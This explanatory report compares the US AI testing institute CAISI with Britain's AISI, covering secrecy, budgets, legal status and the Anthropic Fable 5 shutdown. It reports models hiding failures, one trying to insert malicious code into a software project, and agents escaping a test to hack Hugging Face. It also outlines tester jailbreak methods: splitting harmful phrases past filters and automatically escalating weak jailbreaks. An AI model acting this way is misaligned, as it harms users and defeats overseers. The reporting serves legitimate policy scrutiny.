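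Whether to publish scores is a harder question. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, when run as an agent, never refused to build a working attack. A criminal who reads this knows which model to download, but he could have found out by trying it for an afternoon. A company choosing software for its staff would probably not have tested it, so the public warning does more good than harm here. The balance might be different for an ability that takes months of expert work to uncover.

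The best argument for openness is that testers make mistakes. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA director helps to set the standard and then judges each model against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Brand and Lambert, for example, could dispute CAISI's estimate of how far behind DeepSeek was only because CAISI had published the scores. If the NSA chose poor tasks for a classified benchmark, a company might spend weeks under an undeserved label, or a dangerous model might go unlabeled.

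The public also has an interest in the test results. Hospitals and town councils will have to defend themselves against whatever these models can do, and most of them will never be trusted partners. Voters cannot tell whether a voluntary system is enough without knowing what the tests find.

These arguments mostly concern different kinds of information, so it is possible to sort them:

| Information | Danger in publishing | Value in publishing | Reasonable treatment |
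|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks and unrepaired flaws | High | Low before the repair | Tell the developer; publish a summary after the repair |
| Test questions | High if they use secret flaws | Outsiders could spot faulty ones | Keep secret, but let cleared outsiders check them |
| Scores of unreleased models | Moderate, as they tell thieves what to steal | Early warning | Publish on release |
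| Scores of released models | Usually low | Buyers and defenders can prepare | Publish |
| Signs that a model deceives its users or evades supervision | Usually low | Anyone using the model needs to know | Publish |
| Rules of the framework and criteria for partners | Low | Companies and voters can judge the system | Publish |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate, as they show where to look for the model | Exposes favouritism | Withhold at first |

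The fifth row conflicts most with the halt. Publishing a finding like Anna's, about a model that hides its failures, would barely help a hacker, and everyone who relies on the model would want to know. The reported worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons doesn't justify withholding such a finding, but a general ban on reports would block it too.

A similar division already has broad support. In September a coalition that included the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. In the letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories accepted that he may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies could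 entrench them, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own law.

The exact threshold is probably the part of the framework with the strongest case for secrecy, since a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. The government could redact that number and publish the rest. Its claim that it could not release a single sentence of the seven-page document is hard to believe, because the order already describes the document's purpose, time limit and required protections.

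Partial publication would therefore meet most of the security concern and tell the public much more than it knows now. It would not fully answer the argument about mistakes, because a reader who sees a score but not the questions still has to trust whoever wrote the questions.

Someone independent has to review the secret part. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings, experience with both AI and cybersecurity, and no income from the companies whose models they would assess. The review would take extra time, which is difficult in a 30-day window, but the federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. It also suggests that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

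The Defense Department would choose these centres and already has contracts with them, which is a drawback for anyone looking for a civilian route. CAISI could do the same checking. Its agreements with companies provide for work in classified settings, and the officials who run the benchmark already have to consult Commerce. A CAISI scientist who found a faulty question could then get it corrected without joining a military body, but could not tell colleagues outside government what was wrong with it.

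## Directors, budgets and legal status

A CAISI scientist who spots a faulty question in the NSA's benchmark will get it corrected only if the people above her are free to press the point. Four tests show how free the head of such an institute is:

- Dismissal: who can remove the head, and on what grounds?
- Money: who sets the budget?
- Orders: who can start, redirect or stop a piece of work?
- Law: does a statute protect any of this?

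Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, is well protected from government interference except in its funding, which comes from the Treasury. Parliament created it by statute in 2011 and gave it complete discretion over how it does its job. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss any of its leaders, and can complain about a forecast but can't stop it.

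These tests measure independence from politicians. Both AI institutes also need the companies' consent to test unreleased models, and passing the four tests would not change that.

### Three heads of CAISI in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an alignment researcher from Anthropic, became head of CAISI. He had earlier worked at OpenAI on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. The White House removed him after four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic.

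The two layers of management above CAISI, at NIST and the Commerce Department, did not protect him. The episode also shrinks the pool of possible successors. Most people who understand frontier models well have worked for one of a handful of companies, and a candidate now has to consider whether the president is in a dispute with a company she has worked for.

Chris Fall took over the same month. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research and later ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after about three months. A department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary, which makes the resignation look less like a protest. It also means that CAISI had had no long-term head since Burns left.

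Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent one within weeks. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the post was still vacant. Raman's own job requires Senate confirmation, so he has more standing in Washington than most unit heads. But he also runs the rest of NIST, including its work on atomic clocks and fire safety, and an acting head is badly placed to fight over an awkward test result.

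The autumn renaming followed from an order President Trump signed on 29 September, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The US Department of Commerce announced that it was updating its communications to match. CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also puts innovation ahead of standards. The order did not require that change, which may have been made simply to stay close to the old acronym. The tasks on NIST's page are much the same as those Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set in 2025.

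This was the institute's third name in three years. Neither the name changes nor the new tasks from Lutnick and the White House needed a vote in Congress. White House officials, who do not manage the Commerce Department, reportedly told the institute to stop publishing. CAISI therefore takes orders from several authorities and has no written rule about which of them it may refuse.

### An informal line to the White House

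In the Associated Press story, two former officials said that CAISI had recently received a request to also report informally to an office of the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the story does not identify the office. The headline presents this arrangement as already under way, but the text describes only the request and "ongoing conversations". The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

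Its reply did mention the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had just set up. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the group has no statutory authority. One of its four leaders is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. That could leave CAISI with less to do. Nobody has reported that CAISI answers to the force, but if it did, a civilian institute would have an intelligence chief among its supervisors.

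An informal arrangement is hard to check. Suppose a White House aide calls Priya, the imaginary chemist at CAISI, and suggests that she put off testing a company's model until after its launch. She cannot tell whether this is an order, and her director may never hear about it. Congress would also struggle to find out. It can summon the commerce secretary, but presidents of both parties have said that their close advisers need not testify. Access to records would depend on which office made the call. The White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director have to answer freedom-of-information requests, as they did with Protect Democracy's, but the president's closest advisers are exempt.

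Critics quoted in the story feared that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. That hope is reasonable, because a small unit deep inside a standards agency is easy to ignore. In July, Transformer's main complaint had been that nobody in the federal government or the companies was legally required to listen to CAISI. An aide who can take its findings straight to the president might have more influence than written reports.

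Britain offers some support for this view. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, about how quickly companies were using AI to build more AI. The next day he read from the letter to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), and that afternoon he had it published. A month earlier his government had promised AISI a large increase in funding.

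However, Burnham wanted that letter published because it supported his plans for an international agreement. A letter criticising his policy would be a better test. The American institute would also be moving closer to the White House that removed Burns and reportedly stopped the reports. A director who can lose her job in four days has reason to soften bad news. The Associated Press found no increase in funding by November.

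### What each institute has to spend

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. The Associated Press gives $10 million, which is the yearly allocation. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies replace old computer systems. About a third of CAISI's 2026 funding is therefore borrowed and temporary.

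The comparisons with Britain look inconsistent for the same reason. The Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two sources imply similar budgets for AISI. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, that is roughly £60 million to £67 million a year.

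AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. AISI employs over 100 technical people, so CAISI probably has a few dozen, up from about a dozen in October 2024. AISI's lead in budget is larger than its lead in staff, so it can also spend more on each researcher's salary and computing.

The difference is about to grow. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million ($161 million), enough to cover CAISI's yearly allocation for 16 years. The Treasury did not say how many years the money was for. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's annual budget by almost two thirds, and spent in a single year, it would roughly triple that budget. A larger figure of £500 million, in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), covers AI testing as well as cyber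 defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

The same Treasury package includes a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI gets none of this support, but it gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI tests.

CAISI's funding is slightly more secure in principle, because Congress votes its allocation and a president cannot simply spend it on something else. In Britain the chancellor proposes the budget, and a government with a majority can expect to pass it. But Britain has so far funded its institute more generously, which would probably matter more to a researcher choosing between the two.

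### Bills to write CAISI into law

Two American bills would give CAISI a legal basis. The more modest one, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law and authorise up to $20 million for it. The House science committee debated and amended the bill in the last week of June 2026. Some members wanted more money, but House rules prevented them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

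Even so, the bill would improve CAISI's result on the test of law. A commerce secretary could no longer replace the institute by issuing a press statement, and scientists might be more willing to leave secure jobs for it. Its ability to publish would depend on the bill's wording. If the law had already required CAISI to report its findings, its staff could have cited that requirement when the call came in June.

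Protecting the director would be harder. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, arose after Trump dismissed a Federal Trade Commission member whom a statute was supposed to protect. After that ruling, courts might strike down a clause that let the president remove CAISI's director only for misconduct. Congress would do better to protect CAISI's work, by requiring it to test and publish, than to rely on protecting its director.

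The federation makes a more radical proposal for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so that a developer could not choose a friendly one. Companies that joined would pay fees to fund the audits. Government scientists would then do less of the testing, and safety researchers would be more likely to work for an auditing firm than for the state.

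Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the second bill, the Great American AI Act, which would move CAISI some way in that direction. The bill would authorise $100 million, take CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice.

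The draft also contained a provision overriding state AI laws that was too broad for most Democrats. Transformer judged in July that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be introduced again.

### Energy, State or War

The AI Security and Innovation Act also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into its own agency within the department. Transformer's two sources said some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). They worry that safety may be inconvenient for Commerce, which exists to promote economic growth. These were early conversations, and Transformer did not expect a move soon.

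The Energy Department would give CAISI supercomputers, secure buildings and staff who already handle weapons secrets. The department is civilian, but CAISI's place within it would matter a great deal. Its Office of Science, which Fall once ran, funds open research in physics, biology and computing, while its nuclear security administration designs and maintains warheads. A researcher who objects to weapons work could join CAISI without much difficulty if it were in the Office of Science, but would probably decline if it were in the nuclear security administration.

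Moving CAISI to the State Department would put it in a civilian agency that has no troops and buys no missiles. Diplomats need technical advice to negotiate limits on AI with China and check whether each side keeps them. But the department has few laboratories, so CAISI would have to build or borrow what it needed. Diplomats might also use its tests in bargaining, which would create the same temptation to find American models superior that already exists at Commerce.

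Moving CAISI to the War Department would end the American version of the middle path. Everyone at CAISI would work for a military body, including those who only study whether chatbots help poisoners. The department also wants to use the models itself, so the testers would work for a customer that is impatient to get them. The department does know how to test equipment before soldiers depend on it, and there is a good case for strengthening that work there, but this doesn't require taking over the civilian testers.

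A separate agency within Commerce would change the institute's civilian character the least. It would not resolve the conflict between growth and safety, because the same secretary would still be responsible for both.

### AISI inside the Cabinet Office

AISI has no statute either. It is a directorate, a ministry division with no separate legal existence. Burnham could therefore transfer it to the Cabinet Office without asking Parliament when he dissolved the science department in July 2026.

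According to the UK government's fact sheet, the reorganisation created an agency within the Cabinet Office family to run some services at arm's length, without ministers directing the daily work. The services it names include pensions, security vetting and the government's cars, but not AISI. AISI went instead to the office that also leads on AI strategy and on getting the civil service to use more AI. Like the Commerce Department in the US, that office has an interest in AI succeeding.

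The move brought some confusion. Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, attends cabinet but divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department (Penketh, *All change in government departments for the tech sector*). The Institute for Government warned that moving responsibilities would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. Four months later, the web page with the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described AISI as part of the department Burnham had abolished.

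Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter, are AISI's directors. British law requires the government to appoint most civil servants on merit, and by convention ministers do not dismiss individual officials. That protects a director's employment better than anything Burns had, but a minister who wanted a different kind of institute could still abolish the job through a reorganisation. AISI's leadership has also not been especially stable, since Adam Beaumont, the interim director from GCHQ, stayed less than a year.

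Ministers have been able to direct AISI's work. Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, used a speech to remove bias from the subjects AISI studies. Burnham has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and has offered its expertise to other countries. Most researchers would probably welcome those tasks, but a prime minister could assign unwelcome ones in the same way.

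On paper, therefore, AISI is hardly safer than CAISI. But three prime ministers since 2023 have wanted it to exist, and British civil servants are harder to fire for where they used to work. Both are advantages for someone considering a job there, although a change of government could end the prime minister's support within a week.

### The British argument over legal powers

Labour once planned to make AISI an arm's-length body. Soon after taking office in 2024, Kyle told technology executives that a coming AI bill would do this, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. In January 2025, the government still promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes.

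By July of that year ministers were much less keen on giving AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked whether it would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords a similar answer in October. This approach was a poor fit for AISI, which does much of its work before anyone outside the developer has used the model.

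In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. This led Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, to ask Narayan in a letter of 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) replied to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, without committing to any action, saying that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

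In November Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more definite. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access, make companies report incidents and halt a deployment. Twelve days later Burnham adopted the principle of independent verification, possibly by experts placed inside the companies. He asked the companies to cooperate and did not propose to compel them.

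People who want a law for AISI disagree about what the law should do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent arm's-length body that does research and testing but does not regulate. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a regulator for the most advanced AI that would work from broad principles.

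The proposals solve different problems, as Anna's case shows. She found that a model hides its failures in one run out of twenty. If a minister wants her to delay the report, arm's-length status helps, and it would equally help her institute decline a request from the Ministry of Defence. If the company refuses to let her see its next model, she needs a legal right of access. If the company reads her report and launches anyway, only someone with the power to stop the launch can intervene.

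The body that acts on test findings need not be AISI. A company may show less to a tester who can fine it, and its lawyers will want to attend the meetings. AISI could have independence and a right of access while another body decides what to do with its findings. This would cost more and might be slower in an emergency, but AISI's researchers could keep doing research. Under ControlAI's design, nobody could ignore the testers. That is a considerable advantage when companies already allow their agents onto the open internet, and Parliament could reasonably choose this design if separate bodies proved too slow.

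### France puts security officials in charge

France chose a third design for its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, which it announced in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. INESIA has no legal personality of its own. It is a partnership between the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, a government team that analyses online platforms, and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, acting on behalf of the prime minister, steers it together with a directorate of the economy ministry.

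The secretariat is a coordinating office outside the armed forces. It prepares the meetings at which the president and ministers decide on defence, and chairs the committee that reviews arms exports. A researcher who wants no connection with defence would find INESIA's chain of command harder to accept than AISI's, because AISI's ties to defence are partnerships.

In cybersecurity, though, France separates defence from attack more clearly than the US and UK do. ANSSI only defends networks, and France leaves breaking into them to its intelligence services and armed forces, whereas the NSA and GCHQ do both. Having the word "defence" in an office's name doesn't reliably show how its officials will use a test result.

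INESIA has little legal protection, since a government could end the partnership as easily as it began it. Its members Inria and the measurement laboratory are better protected because they have their own legal status, heads and budgets, and existed for decades before INESIA. If the secretariat steered the partnership towards military work, an Inria scientist could ask to leave the project and would still be employed by Inria.

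## The disputes over Anthropic's models and the institutes' influence

Better legal protection would make it easier for an institute's scientists to report what they find, but someone else would still have to act on the findings. A developer can fix the model, ministers and civilian agencies can change a rule or warn the public, and an army can restrict its use of the model or stop using it. An institute may have a lot of influence over one of these groups and none over another.

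In 2026 the Trump administration made two major decisions about models from Anthropic, whose work CAISI and AISI had both been testing. These cases are a good test of how much the institutes' findings influence government decisions.

### The contract dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then disagreed over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted a new contract allowing use for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to prohibit using Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance inside the United States, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

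When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) dates the designation to February 2026. The label bars the armed forces from using Claude and contractors from using it on Pentagon work. The administration also told every other federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models.

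The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The court considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

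Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, so the September ruling still stood. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

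Neither Herrera and Nolan nor the Brennan Center mentions CAISI having a role in this dispute. This is weak evidence that it had none, since Herrera and Nolan also leave CAISI out of their account of the export restrictions, where it did have a role. A technical briefing to the Pentagon could easily have gone unreported.

CAISI's mandate would have allowed it to help, but nobody was required to ask it. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told it to develop tests with defence agencies. But his instruction to look for hidden weaknesses concerned adversaries' models, and Biden's memorandum, still in force in February, left the testing of systems for military use to whichever agency wanted them. An evaluation also could not have settled the central political question of whether a company should be able to forbid a lawful use of its product.

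Two narrower questions were technical. The first was whether Anthropic could alter a copy of Claude already running on a military network, which bears directly on the risk the court accepted. A tester could examine how the copy receives updates and who has to approve them. The second was whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets without a person. A CAISI researcher who showed that it is not would be giving a warning, but the same test would show the Pentagon what to fix. A researcher who took the job to stay out of weapons work might reasonably answer the question about updates and decline the one about targets.

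The dispute also interfered with testing. Nextgov/FCW reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 amid the dispute. That same month, Trump gave the agency's director the job of deciding which models are dangerous.

### How Commerce took Fable offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved organisations working on cyber defence.

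The US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, whereas a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one particular thing. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief period of testing.

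A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Transformer reports that CAISI also seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline.

The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

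The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both versions were offline by about 10 pm. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access inside the United States counts as an export. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

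Lutnick signed the letter, but several people influenced the decision. The NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on the administration's approved list, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, of ties to China. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the adviser David Sacks and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less important. It also repeats Politico's list of seven officials who discussed the response, which does not include Chris Fall, then head of CAISI.

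Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, gave Congress a different impression in July. He said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, and had needed no review by other departments. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he answered that assessment happens elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

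According to Kessler's answer, assessing models was CAISI's job, but this did not establish that CAISI had recommended the restrictions. The available evidence suggests it had not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards in place in June and the later ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, they would have had little reason to want the model withdrawn, unless they thought its abilities were too dangerous for any safeguard. CAISI was also in a poor position to defend Anthropic, because two months earlier the White House had removed Collin Burns as CAISI's head, partly for having worked at Anthropic.

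AISI warned of progress towards a universal jailbreak, which is potentially more serious than a narrow one, and Anthropic announced this on launch day. There was no visible reaction in Washington. Amazon's finding was smaller, but it led to a shutdown within about a day because Amazon's chief executive could speak directly to the Treasury secretary.

### Why the restrictions ended

The first technical talks took place after the shutdown. On Monday 15 June, three Anthropic specialists explained the safeguards to staff from several offices, including Fall, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban*. Anthropic was therefore briefing CAISI and the other offices after Lutnick had made his decision. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions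 on 30 June.

Lutnick's official reason was that the export-control bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a product reaching people who are not supposed to have it. The word "now" suggests that something had changed, and there are at least three possible changes.

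Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that a letter from Lutnick records the company's agreement to look for security risks, cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had also pressed Commerce to reopen access. The public evidence does not show which of these mattered most.

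The case for the shutdown had weakened too. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but other people can repeat the test on models that are publicly available. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask.

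Sacks blamed Anthropic, saying it had refused to fix the jailbreak, and he denied that its earlier quarrels with the government had anything to do with the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios, more fairly, that Anthropic could have paused access while it investigated.

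CAISI probably helped to end the restrictions, since its tests of the new safeguards gave officials an independent reason to accept them. How much it helped is uncertain because only Anthropic has reported CAISI's verdict. CAISI could not easily confirm it in public because officials had reportedly told it that same month to stop publishing evaluations.

The restrictions did show that a bureau in CAISI's department can take an American model off the market in an afternoon, a power that Britain lacks. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they ignore the voluntary testing in Executive Order 14409. If the bureau routinely waited for CAISI's findings, CAISI's few dozen scientists could have more influence over releases than all of AISI. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that CAISI lead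 evaluation and that Congress define each agency's job.

That had not happened by the next big release. In late June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 so that the government could run safety evaluations, and CAISI was again peripheral to the decision, according to Transformer. The Financial Times reported soon afterwards that CAISI and the NSA would have "a crucial role" in setting and monitoring standards. The framework has stayed secret, so it is hard to tell whether CAISI got that role.

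### What developers have changed

Both institutes have influenced the companies. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* described several universal jailbreaks that government testers had found. In one kind of attack, testers split a harmful phrase into innocent-looking pieces and hid them in a longer text, so that a filter missed the phrase but the model could still reassemble it. Anthropic improved its filters in response. Testers also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one by repeatedly adjusting it, and Anthropic used the result to strengthen its safeguards.

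They could do this because they had unusual access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that they received models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. An outside researcher with an ordinary account would have seen only the released models.

AISI's contribution is easier to see in more recent documents. Developers usually publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model, describing how they tested it. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also discusses AISI results on safety regressions that Anthropic included in its card. A company gains little by publicizing a regression, so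 the inclusion of these results is some evidence that Anthropic takes the testers seriously.

The gap between the institutes may be smaller than it appears from the cards, because CAISI may have reported flaws that nobody disclosed. Its agreements with companies provide for confidentiality, and its partners include agencies that would not want a company to describe their methods.

AISI's July incident, in which a model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, also led to changes. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them, according to Ticong. Anthropic accepted that its security controls and the model's behaviour both contributed. It paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. In later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared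 with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had not finished reviewing AISI's transcripts by then, so AISI deserves little credit for the improvement.

Weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, which had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give AISI its newest models. The Cabinet Office maintained that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and others. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations doesn't explain AISI's loss of access, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 under similar restrictions.

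Britain's influence on developers is better documented than America's, but it depends on voluntary cooperation that companies can withdraw. America's influence is also real, and it may be more secure because a company that refuses CAISI now has to consider Lutnick's letter.

### What reached civilian policy

In Britain, AISI's advice reaches the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Burnham read out its directors' letter to a committee of MPs in November, and the institute works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Transformer concludes that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, and that its work informs regulation. But AISI has the most influence where ministers already agree with it. They have not given it a legal right to test models, even after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that summer.

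CAISI has had its clearest effect on policy towards Chinese models. Congressmen used its DeepSeek evaluation in campaigning to keep the company's products off government devices. Its record on American models is poor, and secrecy does not adequately explain this. Journalists named the people who argued over Fable, and Kessler answered questions about it in public. A congresswoman asked him about a report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. If CAISI's tests had decided the matter, Kessler had good reason to say so then.

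In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, so it presumably already knew about the discovery. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States then briefed the NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Banks and hospitals will need the same warning as intelligence agencies, and the newer standards come from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

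Neither institute is publicly known to have played a part in this, but the news is too recent and the subject too sensitive to conclude that they played none. CAISI could have been among the first to hear, and AISI's staff could have helped the NCSC check the mathematics. Still, a British agency apparently learned of a danger in unreleased American models from the American government. AISI was supposed to spot such dangers early, and it is less likely to do so if companies stop sending it their newest models.

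### What is known about military use

No British or American military body is publicly known to have changed how it uses an AI model because of a finding from AISI or CAISI. The Pentagon stopped using Claude over a contract dispute, and as far as outsiders know, no test result influenced that decision.

Secrecy could explain much of this. An army that discovered a weakness in a system already in service would not announce it, and the most useful briefings would probably be classified. Outsiders cannot see what Dstl does with AISI's results, or what defence agencies do with the results from CAISI's taskforce.

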